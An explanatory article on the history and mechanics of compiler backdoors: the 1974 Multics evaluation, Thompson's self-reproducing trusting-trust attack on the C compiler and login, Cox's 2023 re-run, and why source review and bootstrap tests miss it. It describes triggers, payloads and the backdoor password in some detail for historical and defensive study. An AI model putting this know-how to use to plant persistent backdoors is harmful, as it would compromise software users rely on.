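# Compiler backdoors, the trusting-trust attack and the limits of source-code review

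## Source code, compilers and what a code review assumes

A compiler translates human-readable source code into a form a computer can run. A compiler backdoor is a hidden function that a compiler adds to the software it builds. In the trusting-trust attack, a corrupted compiler also adds the corruption to later copies of itself, so it persists while all the source code stays clean. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the attack famous in a lecture published in 1984, but two US Air Force officers had described it ten years earlier. The attack matters because much of computer security depends on people reading code. AI models pose a similar difficulty because their behaviour comes largely from training, not from code a reviewer could read.

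### From text to machine code

Programmers write *source code*, which is text in a language such as C or Go that other people can read and change. A processor can run only machine code, which consists of numbers that stand for elementary operations such as copying a value or jumping to another place in memory. A program in this form that is ready to run is called an *executable*, or binary. A *compiler* translates source code into an executable.

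Here is a complete program in the language C:

```
int main(void) { return 42; }
```

All it does is stop and hand the number 42 back to the operating system. From this line, a C compiler for an ordinary Intel or AMD processor can produce six bytes, which programmers usually write in base sixteen:

```
B8 2A 00 00 00     put the number 42 in the register eax
C3                 return
```

B8 is the instruction, 2A is 42 in base sixteen, and the zeros pad the number to four bytes. The finished file is much larger, often thousands of bytes, because the build tools add start-up code to those six bytes that the programmer did not write.

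Suppose someone changes 2A to 2B. The program now returns 43, but the source code still contains 42, so a reviewer cannot find the fault by reading it. The change is easy to spot in six bytes, but a large program has millions. Compilation also discards the comments and many of the names that make source code intelligible, and a compiler that optimises for speed reorders and merges what is left. Reviewers prefer to read source code for these reasons.

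### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program, so it has source code that somebody has to compile. Many compilers are *self-hosting*, meaning that their developers write them in the language they compile and build each new version with an earlier executable of the compiler. They do this mostly for practical reasons. People who design a language like to work in it, and users who know the language can read and repair the compiler. If the developers find a way to generate faster code, the compiler also runs faster once they rebuild it with the improved version. A compiler is also a large, complex program, so compiling it is a decent test of the compiler's output.

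A compiler doesn't have to be written in the language it compiles. The developers of Go, a language from Google, at first kept its compiler in C. According to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), they wanted to focus on making Go a good language for distributed systems rather than for writing compilers.

The first version of a self-hosting compiler needs a compiler for a language that does not have one yet. Developers usually solve this by writing that first version in another language. Once it works, they rewrite the compiler in the new language, compile the rewrite with the old version, and from then on build each release with an earlier one. In Go's case, Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, compiles Go 1.5, which compiles Go 1.6, and so on. Anyone can still repeat this sequence of builds, starting with Go 1.4.

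Source code alone is not enough to build a self-hosting compiler. Someone with only the complete source of Go 1.6 cannot run it. They also need an executable of an earlier compiler, which was itself built using an earlier executable. Even Go 1.4 needs a C compiler, which was built using earlier compilers. This chain ends in executable code that people have to accept as given, called a *bootstrap seed*.

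### What a source review takes for granted

Reading source code does catch backdoors. Around 1994, a developer at the software company Borland added a special account to the InterBase database, with the user name "politically" and the password "correct". It gave complete control over the database, and customers could neither change nor delete it by normal means. Every version included the account for years. In July 2000 Borland released the source code to the public, and outside developers found the account in it within six months. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), recounts the case and adds that Jim Starkey, who had launched InterBase but left before the change, believed the account was innocently meant to let one part of the software communicate with another.

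A reviewer who reads source code and then vouches for a running program also assumes that the executable does what the source specifies. Wheeler says that an executable *corresponds* to its source code if and only if it always behaves as the source specifies, provided that the environment in which it runs behaves correctly. An executable that does not correspond to its supposed source is a *corrupted executable*. If someone corrupted it on purpose, it is *maliciously corrupted*.

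The word "always" is an important part of this definition. Suppose a login program's source code checks each user's password and does nothing else. If the executable does that correctly for everybody but also admits anyone who types one secret word, it is corrupted, even if it runs for years without a visible fault. The proviso about the environment excludes cases where a defective processor makes an executable misbehave even though it matches its source code. The basic definition does not depend on intent, so an accidental bug in a compiler can also produce a corrupted executable.

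The definition allows a source to have more than one correct executable. Two uncompromised compilers will normally turn the same source into different bytes, and both results can correspond to it. A reviewer therefore cannot conclude that one of two executables is corrupt merely because they differ.

A program can be unsafe even when its executable matches its source code. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to slip two lines into the kernel of the Linux operating system. The lines used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in C, where a reader would expect the double equals sign that compares two values. If the change had gone in, even an uncompromised compiler would have produced an executable with a security hole. The developers' change-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers read the lines and recognised an attack. Source review is the right defence against this kind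 of attack, but it can't detect a hole that first appears when the compiler translates the source.

A compiler can add code to a program even when no attacker is involved. In 2016 programmers discovered that an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 inserted telemetry calls, which report usage, into the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that this happened by default and with little documentation. It is debatable whether this amounts to corruption, since all compilers add some supporting code. But developers could not have learned of the calls by reading their own source code.

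### Trusted and trustworthy

Everyone who runs a program relies on the compiler that built it, usually without thinking about it. Security engineers call the compiler *trusted*, which misleads outsiders because the word is praise in ordinary speech. According to KAIST's *Trustyworthy Computing*, the US Department of Defense defines a trusted component as one that can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that will not fail. In this usage, a trusted compiler is one that can harm the people who rely on it if it is bad. The claim that it is also *trustworthy*, meaning that it deserves their reliance, needs evidence.

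Software and its suppliers can easily be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse. Wheeler describes an attacker who writes a useful program, planning to plant something in it later, and meanwhile becomes a trusted but not trustworthy supplier. A compiler that a careful programmer wrote but nobody uses may be trustworthy without being trusted. Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. In *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, Gollmann traced the word "trust" through several branches of computer security and found many meanings, some of them contradictory. He thought this did little harm within a single field, but a good deal where fields meet or where experts address the public.

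Wheeler accepts that everyone has to rely on others, since nobody grows all their own food or builds their own shelter from their own materials, but he doesn't accept that this makes worrying about compilers pointless. The trusting-trust attack troubled him because people who relied on an executable had no practical way to check independently that it matched the source. Someone who buys food can rely on the possibility of inspection without inspecting every meal, but for a long time compiler users had no practical form of inspection to rely on.

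### The 1974 evaluation of Multics

*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a report for the US Air Force published in June 1974, was the first publication to describe a compiler backdoor that perpetuates itself. The report was meant to inform a purchase by the Air Force Data Services Center, which had to serve Pentagon users at every classification level from unclassified to top secret. The military normally dedicated a computer to the highest level of material on it and cleared all its users to that level, which wasted machines and staff. A planning panel had estimated that this cost the Air Force perhaps an extra $100 million a year. The Center hoped to put users with different clearances on one shared machine, and was considering Multics, a time-sharing operating system from the manufacturer Honeywell.

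The designers of Multics had made security a goal from the beginning, in 1965. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), a retrospective on the evaluation report, called it the most secure operating system available in the industry at the time of the evaluation. When the Air Force first proposed a joint project to improve its security, Honeywell declined, saying Multics was secure enough. The Air Force carried out the evaluation to obtain evidence that it was not.

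Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, and Roger Schell, a major, worked at the Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts. Both had once worked on Multics at MIT. Between March 1972 and June 1973 they looked for ways to break into Multics on the Honeywell 645 computer. They perfected their methods on a machine at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, before using them on the one at MIT. They found weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures, and concluded that Multics could not withstand a deliberate attack and was unfit for open use. They still considered it better designed than its competitors and thought that, with some improvements, it could serve a group of users who all held at least a Secret clearance.

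A penetrator who has broken into a system can leave a *trap door*, an older term for a backdoor, to get back in later. Karger and Schell considered where a penetrator might hide one. A careful reader may find a change to the source code, because it appears in the system's printed listings. A patch to a routine's compiled code appears in no listing, so staff could detect it only by comparing the executable code with the compiler's listing bit by bit. But such a patch disappears when somebody recompiles the routine, so the maintenance staff could protect themselves by regularly recompiling the whole system. Karger and Schell warned that this precaution might help a penetrator who had also altered the source code.

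They then described a trap door that would survive even a complete recompilation. Most of ring 0, the innermost part of Multics, was written in PL/I. A penetrator could alter the PL/I compiler to detect when it was compiling a ring 0 module and insert a trap door into the executable code without showing it in the listing. The compiler was self-hosting, meaning that it was itself written in PL/I, so staff who tried to clean it by rebuilding it would have to use the corrupted version, which could insert the trap door again. A footnote in the report extends the point to assemblers, which translate a notation very close to machine code, so writing in a lower-level language does not remove the risk.

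Karger and Schell judged a compiler trap door significantly harder to make than the others, because its author would need to know the compiler's design in detail. They still thought it practical, at perhaps five times the cost of the break-ins they had carried out themselves. They added that even several hundred times that cost would be nominal to a foreign agent.

The officers did not build it, but they did patch executable code, starting with a ring 0 routine on the 645. The patched routine checked the 72 bits that followed one of its ordinary inputs. If those bits matched a secret password, it copied a word of memory from one chosen place to another, which let the caller read or change anything in ring 0. The password kept anyone from setting off the trap door by accident. The officers patched every library copy and reset the modification dates, because administrators checked the dates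 for unauthorised changes.

This trap door never reached customers, since Honeywell was phasing out the 645. A second one did. Karger and Schell planted it at MIT in the development system for the successor machine, the 6180, and confirmed that Honeywell then delivered it to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless, though changing a single instruction would have armed it. The 1974 report contained a hint of its existence, yet nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an intensive security audit at a General Motors site ran into an odd error code. (Elsewhere in the retrospective the two men write that they left no trap doors behind, which is hard to square with this story unless they meant only the MIT site.)

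The experiments therefore show only that a manufacturer could unknowingly ship hidden executable code to a security-conscious customer. The claim that a compiler could preserve such code through recompilation remained only an argument, though a convincing one, until Thompson wrote a working version for Unix. In his lecture, he credited an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer identify. 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022) matches his description to the 1974 report. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

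The Air Force's contract obliged Honeywell to deliver source code to the Pentagon so that the customer could recompile the system. Recompiling would have removed a patch like the ones Karger and Schell planted, but it would not have helped against a corrupted PL/I compiler. The US government's later criteria for secure systems, known as the Orange Book, addressed this risk. For the highest class, A1, vendors had to generate new versions from source using a compiler under strict configuration control, meaning that they controlled and recorded every change to it. Karger and Schell trace this rule to their report. Such control makes it harder to corrupt a compiler from then on, but it cannot show that the compiler was clean when the control began.

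A careful reader of source code can work out what a program will do if the compiler translates it faithfully. What can that reader conclude about the program that runs if the compiler may be malicious?

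## How Thompson's compiler backdoor works

Ken Thompson argued that a reader can conclude very little from source code about whether a program is safe. He made the argument in October 1983, in his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, which he shared with Dennis Ritchie for their work on Unix. A three-page printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), followed in August 1984. Thompson began with a program that prints its own text. He then showed how a compiler can pass on a fact that is no longer in its source code, and combined the two tricks into a backdoor.

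### A program that prints its own text

As a student, Thompson competed with friends to write the shortest program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. Programmers now call such a program a *quine*. A quine cannot simply store a quoted copy of its whole source and print it, because that copy would have to include another quoted copy, and so on without end.

The solution is to store the text once, with a gap in it, and use it twice. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025) gives a two-line example in the language Python:

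```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is `s = `, the stored text in quotation marks, a line break and `print(s % s)`. This output matches the two lines above character for character. The template doesn't need to contain a copy of itself, because the program inserts the copy when it runs.

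Thompson's own example, in C, stores the body of the program as a list of characters. It prints the list first as numbers and then as ordinary text. He pointed out two properties that he would need later: another program can easily write a program of this kind, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest. In the Python version, a programmer only has to add the extra material in both places:

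```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nx = 2 + 2'
print(s % s)
x = 2 + 2
```

This program prints all three of its lines. The extra line here does a harmless sum, but it could be anything, including a backdoor.

### A fact that only the executable contains

C programmers write `\n` in a piece of text when they want a line break. The compiler has to turn those two characters into a single number, which is 10 in the usual character code. Thompson showed an idealised version of the part of the C compiler that does this:

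```
c = next();
if (c == '\\') {
    c = next();
    if (c == 'n')
        c = '\n';
}
```

The code reads a character. If it is a backslash (written `\\` in C), the code reads another, and if that one is an `n`, the result is `'\n'`. The source thus defines `\n` in terms of itself. This works because the C compiler is self-hosting, so an earlier executable compiles this source and turns the resulting `'\n'` into 10. The new executable then contains the number 10 and can do the same when it compiles the next version, although 10 appears nowhere in the source.

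Someone has to give the compiler a character's numeric code once. Thompson illustrated this with `\v`, the vertical tab, whose code is 11. If a developer adds a line with `c = '\v'`, the existing compiler rejects it because it has no translation for `\v` yet. So the developer writes `c = 11`, compiles the compiler and installs the result. The developer can then change the line to `c = '\v'`, and every later compiler will still translate `\v` correctly. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

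If the developer had typed 12 by mistake, the new executable would translate `\v` as 12. Once the developer had restored the line `c = '\v'`, each new compiler would inherit the 12 from the one that compiled it. A reviewer would see only the restored line, which is correct. An accident can therefore produce a corrupted executable that survives a rebuild from clean source, even without a self-reproducing program.

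The wrong number survives because the clean source contains `\v`. When the old compiler translates `\v` while compiling the new compiler, it copies the wrong number into the new one. The clean source has no corresponding line for a backdoor, so a corrupted compiler must insert the missing code itself, using the technique of a self-printing program.

### Two insertions

Thompson targeted `login`, the Unix program that asks users for a name and password. He altered the compiler so that, when it recognised the source of `login`, it added code to accept one particular password for any user, as well as the correct one. Security researchers call the condition that activates hidden behaviour the *trigger*, and the hidden behaviour the *payload*. In this change, the trigger is the source of `login` and the payload is the extra code.

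By itself, the change is easy to discover because it is visible in the compiler's source. An attacker could build a corrupted executable and then delete the change from the source. But the next time someone rebuilt the compiler from that source, the new compiler would be clean, and so would every copy of `login` built with it.

Thompson therefore made a second insertion, which the compiler's own source triggers. Its payload is a self-reproducing program that puts both insertions into the new compiler. Code that only copied the `login` insertion would not be enough: the next compiler would corrupt `login` but would not pass the corruption on, and the attack would die out at the following rebuild. The attacker then takes three steps:

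1. Add both insertions to the compiler's source and compile it with the clean compiler, which gives a corrupted executable.
2. Install that executable as the system's official compiler.
3. Restore the clean source.

From then on, the compromised compiler adds the insertions whenever it compiles the compiler and the extra password whenever it compiles `login`, even though the source code of both programs is clean.

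### The code Thompson kept

Thompson illustrated the lecture with schematic fragments of C and did not publish the working program. At a Linux conference in March 2023, he said that he still had the code and had been waiting since the paper for somebody to ask for it. Russ Cox, a programmer on the Go project, saw the recording that September, asked for the code and got it.

Cox published Thompson's backdoor code with a line-by-line commentary in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, in an archive named `nih.a`, for "not invented here". Both files had been public since July on one of the old tapes that Ritchie had given to a Unix archive in 1997, but no one had noticed them.

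Thompson's backdoor adds code to a program's source text before the compiler translates it. The preprocessor, an early stage of the C compiler, reads the source one line at a time, and the corrupted compiler runs an extra function, `codenih`, on each line. If the line begins with certain characters, `codenih` appends more C code to it without changing the source file on disk. The later stages then translate the longer line as though a programmer had written it.

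In the source of `login`, the function looks for this line:

```
namep = crypt(pwbuf);
```

The line encrypts the password the user has typed so that `login` can compare it with the encrypted password on file. The appended code checks whether the user typed "codenih". If so, it skips to the end of both encrypted passwords, so `login` compares two empty strings, which match. Any other password goes through the normal check. The backdoor opens every existing account, including the administrator's.

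The compiler's own source was in a file called `cc.c`. The function `codenih` recognises it by the line `av[4] = "-P";`, which is unlikely to occur in other programs. It then looks for `while(getline()) {`, which starts the loop that reads the source, and appends a call to itself there. This second line is so common that `codenih` ignores it unless it has already found the first. When it later reaches `fflush(obuf);`, which writes out the preprocessor's remaining output, it appends a call to another function, `repronih`.

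The clean source does not contain the functions that those two calls refer to, so `repronih` adds them, using the same method as the Python program. It holds a list of numbers that encode the text of Thompson's file, with a percent sign where the list belongs. It prints the text before the percent sign, then the whole stored text as numbers, then the text after the percent sign. So the later stages of the compiler receive the clean source, the two added calls and the complete text of both functions, including the list. The 20-line script prepares the first copy by converting Thompson's file to numbers and putting them where the list belongs.

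Programmers could ask the compiler to print the preprocessor's output, which would have exposed the added code, so Thompson made `codenih` do nothing when they used that option.

Matching exact text kept the program short but made it fragile. If a programmer had renamed `pwbuf` in `login`, the next build of `login` would not have contained the backdoor. A change to one of the three lines in `cc.c` could have stopped the compiler from reproducing the corruption. Karger and Schell had expected such an attack to need detailed knowledge of the compiler, but Thompson's code relies on only a few of the compiler's lines. To keep a backdoor working through years of development, an attacker would probably need a way of recognising the source that tolerates more changes.

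### Running it in 2023

Cox ran the code in an emulator of Sixth Edition Unix, which dates from 1975. He added the two calls to a copy of `cc.c` by hand and put Thompson's prepared file at the end, which lengthened the source from 12,902 to 20,501 bytes. He then built clean and corrupted compilers and used each of them on the clean source:

| Compiler used | Source it compiled | Size of the new compiler |
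|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Clean | Modified | 12,918 bytes |
| Corrupted | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

In the last row, clean source has produced a corrupted compiler. This executable differed in six bytes from the corrupted compiler that built it, but only because the compiler records the name of the source file and Cox had called his modified copy `ccevil.c`. After one more round, the corrupted compiler produced an exact copy of itself from clean source.

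Cox then installed it as the system's compiler and rebuilt the compiler from clean source once more. The result was again 12,918 bytes. He also rebuilt `login` from clean source and logged in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

The extra 2,194 bytes stand out in the table because Cox had a clean compiler for comparison. Someone who had only used the corrupted one would get 12,918 bytes every time and have no reason to think that size was unusual.

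To show that the 1970s attack still works, Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler. It changes source text as the compiler reads it, so that a program meant to print "hello, world" prints "backdoored!" instead. It also reinserts itself when the compiler reads its own source. Cox installed this compiler, removed his changes from the source, confirmed that version control showed no differences, and had the compiler rebuild itself, which Go's release process does not require. The test program still printed "backdoored!".

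### The trial at Bell Labs

Thompson wrote the code more than eight years before the lecture. The two files were last modified on 19 June 1975, and they must be later than the Fifth Edition of Unix, released in June 1974, because the backdoor could not have reproduced itself in that edition. Its preprocessor ignored any file that did not begin with a `#`, and the compiler's source did not begin with one. Cox thinks Thompson probably wrote the code in early 1975.

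Ritchie (1982) publicly described both insertions before the lecture, in *Joy of reproduction*, a November 1982 message to an online discussion group. He added that "we" had installed the corrupted program on another system at Bell Labs, where it lasted several months.

Cox compared many retellings of this trial and concluded that the victims were the group behind the Programmer's Workbench (PWB), a version of Unix for software developers. Some accounts, including the *“Unix Support Group” event* entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, name a different group.

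Thompson said in 2023 that he had "got somebody to steal" the compiler under controlled conditions. In the Unix Heritage Society mailing list thread *Thompson trojan put into practice*, McIlroy (2021) recalled that a vigilant person at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and grabbed it.

Taking a compiler in this way was normal. John Mashey, who used one of the PWB systems, replied to Ritchie's message the day it appeared. In *Joy of Reproduction*, Mashey (1982) explained that people could seldom compile the newest C compiler source with an old C compiler. As the `\v` example shows, the new source may use features that the old executable cannot translate. Anyone who wanted the latest compiler therefore needed a ready-made executable, and Thompson's attack depended on somebody accepting one.

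Because of a bug, the PWB copy added a zero byte to a piece of stored text each time it compiled itself. Cox identifies this text as the list of numbers in `repronih`. Thompson (2021), replying to McIlroy in the same thread, recalled that the PWB staff recompiled the compiler, saw it grow by a byte, and saw it grow again when they repeated this. They "played with it" until they broke the self-reproducing part.

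Thompson's memory cannot be exact, because Sixth Edition Unix rounded the size of executables up to an even number of bytes. Cox points out that the file must have grown by two bytes at every other compilation. Thompson did not keep the faulty version, and the code he sent Cox does not have the bug. Wheeler warns against expecting future attackers to make the same mistake, since they can easily check that a corrupted compiler reproduces itself exactly.

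The PWB staff may not have understood what they had found. Thompson wrote in 2021 that he was not sure they ever did, and in 2023 he said they had not found out. Wheeler wrote in his 2009 dissertation that nobody ever detected the attack. He has since corrected this and now says that the bug eventually made the backdoor fail, but that he has no evidence anyone recognised it as an attack.

Mashey wrote in a 1982 message that the users found the backdoor because the compiler's list of names included a function that never appeared in the source. According to Mashey, Thompson had been "lazy" and written the extra code as a function, and the users would have missed it otherwise. Linderman (2021), also in the mailing-list thread, remembered that Larry Wehr had found the stray name with `nm`, a tool that lists the names in an executable, possibly after noticing the growth.

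Mashey doubted that anyone would have known what had happened if Thompson had not left "everything lying around" on the research machine, which implies that somebody did work it out. His account deserves more weight than the other recollections because he wrote it about seven years after the event, while they came more than four decades later. The PWB staff probably noticed the anomaly but learned what it meant from Thompson's files.

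The accounts also give different causes for the end of the trial, either of which would have been enough. Thompson thought the staff had broken the backdoor's ability to reproduce itself while experimenting. Ritchie wrote that somebody copied a clean executable from another system.

Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the backdoor, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the US National Security Agency was acquiring the system at about that time. Thompson did not say in his lecture whether the backdoor had been distributed, as LeFebvre (1985) noted in *Trojan horses*. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* reproduces a 2011 email in which Thompson confirmed that he had built the compiler but not distributed it.

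The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, still carries a rumour to the contrary. Its editor had heard two reports that the corrupted `login` reached the company BBN, where somebody used it to log in as "kt". Thompson told Cox that this could not have happened. Cox also considers the story false, and adds that the backdoor works only with existing account names. BBN could have had a "kt" account, so this limitation does not rule the story out, but two unattributed reports are weak evidence against the word of both Thompson and Ritchie.

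### Did Thompson also alter the disassembler?

Wheeler wrote in his dissertation that Thompson had subverted the disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions, to hide the backdoor from people who inspected the compiler's executable. Elsewhere in the dissertation, he named the symbolic debugger instead, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The claim has spread widely and makes the attack sound much harder to discover.

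The released code does not support the claim that Thompson also subverted the disassembler. It alters only `login` and the C compiler, and its only concealment is the precaution about the preprocessor's output. The PWB group ran a different version, so the released code does not quite settle the matter. But Thompson did not mention a subverted disassembler in his lecture or in his 2021 message, and neither did Ritchie or Mashey in 1982. The PWB staff also found the stray function with an ordinary inspection tool, which would be surprising if Thompson had subverted the disassembler to hide it.

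In *Viral Unix Compiler*, a message to a Unix mailing list, Shoppa speculated that Thompson might have altered `od`, a tool that prints the bytes of a file. He thought that patching all the other tools would be far more complicated than the original attack. An attacker could try altering such tools, but there is no good evidence that Thompson did.

### Thompson's moral

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of checking source code will protect people from using untrusted code. He had used the C compiler as his example, but he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode. He expected such bugs to be harder to detect at lower levels.

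In Cox's demonstration, the sources of both `login` and the compiler were clean, and a reviewer could have read every line without learning that "codenih" would open the administrator's account. Rebuilding both programs with the installed compiler did not remove the backdoor. The demonstration also shows that a skilled programmer can write such a backdoor in about 120 lines of code.

The advice to rely only on code you created yourself is harder to defend. Someone who wrote every line of `login` would still get the backdoor by compiling it with Thompson's compiler. To be safe, they would also have to write the compiler and, by Thompson's reasoning, the assembler and the microcode. People can also learn something about code that others wrote. Thompson ruled out checks on source code, but the PWB staff found the stray function by examining the executable.

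The demonstration does not show that such a backdoor is undetectable, or that it would survive years of changes to the compiler. Thompson also needed someone to install his executable. Cox says attackers today have far easier ways to compromise software, because people routinely download and run strangers' code that almost nobody checks.

The corruption also lasts only while people build each new compiler with a corrupted one. If Ritchie's account is right, a single executable from another system ended the trial at PWB. Diverse double-compiling, Wheeler's method for detecting the attack, likewise depends on a compiler from outside.

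## Why recompiling, testing and disassembling can miss it

Someone who suspects a compiler can try several obvious checks before seeking outside help. Most of these checks catch some kind of tampering, but a compiler corrupted by the trusting-trust attack can give the same results as a clean one on any of them.

### Reading and rebuilding

Goerigk (2000), in *Compiler Verification Revisited*, showed that even a mathematical proof that a compiler's source code is correct, the most demanding form of source review, does not guarantee that its executable is correct. He used ACL2, a theorem prover for a Lisp-like language, to study a small self-hosting compiler. Würthinger (2006), in *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2*, explains that the proof of that compiler establishes that if a valid program gives a result after compilation, the result is the one its source code specifies. The proof takes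 more than 100 theorems and is more complex than the compiler. But it covers only the compiler's source, and a malicious compiler can turn that source into an executable that behaves differently.

In the talk *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2*, Goerigk (2000) divided the work of producing a trustworthy compiler into three steps: specify the translation, write source code that follows the specification, and produce an executable that matches the source. He could cite decades of research on the first two steps, but for the third he found "virtually nothing, only demands".

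Rebuilding from clean source catches simpler attacks. If somebody has swapped a program's executable for a malicious one, a user can compile the source again and see that the result differs. The compiler must be *deterministic*, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. But if the compiler is corrupted, it inserts the same malicious code again, and the rebuilt file matches the corrupted one exactly.

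Users who insist on receiving only source code and compile everything themselves still need a compiler to start with. Wheeler adds that an attacker could put the malicious code in the compiler's source for one release and delete it in a later one. Anyone who compiled the earlier release without noticing would have a corrupted compiler, and a review of the later source would not find the malicious code.

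### The compiler bootstrap test

Many compiler projects build the compiler with itself repeatedly and compare the results. One of them is GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, which most Linux distributions use. Let c(s, x) stand for the executable that compiler x produces from source s. Let s be the compiler's own source and b an existing compiler that can translate it. The developers build three executables:

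```
m0 = c(s, b)
m1 = c(s, m0)
m2 = c(s, m1)
```

The compiler passes if m1 and m2 are identical, byte for byte.

The files m0 and m1 will usually differ, because b produced m0 and m0 produced m1, and the two compilers may choose different instructions. But m0 and m1 both come from s, so they should behave the same way. Compiling s with m0 gives m1, and compiling it with m1 gives m2, so m1 and m2 should be identical.

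Wheeler states this as a theorem taken from Goerigk, who credited the test to a 1986 textbook by Niklaus Wirth. If b, s and m0 are correct, s and m0 are deterministic, every compilation finishes and the hardware works, then m1 = m2. A mismatch therefore proves that at least one of these conditions has failed, and developers find many accidental errors this way. But m1 can equal m2 even when a condition has failed.

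The test can miss an innocent mistake too. In a variation on Thompson's vertical-tab example, suppose b translates `\v` as 12 instead of 11. Then m0, m1 and m2 all inherit the error, and the compiler passes. The test also cannot reveal errors in language features that the compiler's own source never uses.

Würthinger works through a malicious case based on Goerigk's. The corrupted compiler, m\*, follows three rules, where m is a correct executable of the same compiler:

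```
c(s, m*)     = m*
c(login, m*) = a login program with a backdoor
c(p, m*)     = c(p, m)   for any other program p
```

Suppose the developers unknowingly use m\* as their starting compiler b:

```
m0 = c(s, m*) = m*
m1 = c(s, m0) = c(s, m*) = m*
m2 = c(s, m1) = c(s, m*) = m*
```

All three executables are corrupted, and m1 and m2 are identical. The source s stays clean and may even have been proved correct. To make m\*, an attacker adds two conditional statements and a self-reproducing function to a copy of s, then compiles the copy once with an uncorrupted compiler.

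Wheeler converted Goerigk's correct and corrupted compilers to Common Lisp and ran them. Both correctly compiled a program that calculates factorials, and each reproduced itself from the correct compiler's source code. Their outputs differed when they compiled a program called "login".

The test does catch careless attackers. Thompson's compiler at Bell Labs would eventually have failed it because the compiler grew as people recompiled it, but a careful attacker would run the test first.

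### Tests that never meet the trigger

Ordinary testing can also miss the backdoor, because Thompson's `login` behaves correctly unless somebody enters the password "codenih". Even a tester who knew that the password was seven lower-case letters would be unlikely to guess it, because there are 26⁷, or about eight billion, possibilities.

Testing the compiler directly can also miss a backdoor. Regehr, a computer scientist, describes running a million randomly generated programs through GCC and two other C compilers with optimisation turned off. GCC translated one program wrongly. In another run of a million a few weeks later, none of the compilers made a detectable mistake. These results are good evidence that accidental errors are rare in that setting. But Thompson's compiler would probably have passed too, because a random program is very unlikely to contain the line `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`.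 A tester who compiled the real `login` would still have to know what the resulting executable should contain.

Monitoring a compiler while it runs doesn't help much either. Security tools look for unusual activity, such as a program that unexpectedly changes other files. A compiler's normal work is to read source code and write executables, and a corrupted compiler does the same. In principle, a tool could continually compare what an executable does with what its source specifies. Wheeler points out that this would slow the computer down, and that the tool would be far more complex than a compiler and could itself be attacked.

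### Inspecting the machine code

Inspecting the executable is more promising, because the malicious instructions have to be somewhere in the file. The main obstacle is the amount of code in a compiler. Spencer (1998), in a message about detecting corrupted compilers, wrote that people had verified executables by hand for small, critical aerospace systems but that this was impractical in general. Compilers also change often, and optimisation makes it hard to match the instructions to the source. Goerigk nevertheless recommended systematically comparing a compiler's source with its machine code, which could expose the attack but would take an enormous amount of work for an industrial compiler.

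Automatic scanners flag suspicious signs, such as network functions in a program that should not need them or stored text that resembles a password. An attacker can run the same scanners and revise the malicious code until they no longer flag it.

A disassembler can also mislead its user if a corrupted compiler built it. The compiler would recognise the disassembler's source and add code that hides the malicious instructions. Schneier's January 2006 blog post *Countering "Trusting Trust"* repeats the unsupported claim that Thompson's compiler did this. An attacker could do it, but would also have to alter every other tool an inspector might use. One of Schneier's readers, Carlo Graziani, suggested examining the file on another computer with tools known to be good, or starting the machine from a separate disc. If those tools are clean, they will show the file's true contents, but the inspector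 will still have to understand millions of instructions.

### Changing the language or the compiler

An *interpreter* runs a program directly from its source code. If `login` were written in an interpreted language, a C compiler would never compile it, so it could not insert a backdoor that way. But somebody has to compile the interpreter, and a corrupted interpreter could look for `login` in the source code it runs, much as Thompson's compiler did. Wheeler concludes that switching to an interpreted language only moves the point of attack.

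Another of Schneier's readers, who signed as "NS", objected that a compiler cannot recognise interpreters for languages that nobody has invented yet. This is a good argument if the attacker can corrupt the compiler only once, but a weaker one if the attacker can update the corruption after a new interpreter appears.

Rebuilding everything with a different compiler removes the original corruption if the new compiler is clean, but the user then relies on the new compiler and has to protect it just as carefully. The two compilers may also share an ancestor, since developers often build the first version of a compiler with an existing one. A second compiler is more useful as a check on the first, which is the idea behind diverse double-compiling.

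### How long could such an attack last?

The compiler m\* would not last long in a real project. It recognises s by comparing the whole text, so if a developer renames one variable, m\* compiles the new source normally and produces a clean compiler. With a looser comparison, m\* would replace every new version with a copy of itself, and users would notice that none of the new features worked. Thompson avoided this second problem by adding code to whatever source the compiler received, but his attack still relied on matching a few exact lines.

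No program can always tell whether source code is a compiler by what the code does, so an attacker cannot build a backdoor that reliably recognises a compiler however its developers write it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program R could always tell whether source code was a working C compiler. Take any program P with a fixed input, and write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, acts as a C compiler. The new program is a working compiler if and only if P stops. R could therefore solve Turing's problem, so R cannot exist.

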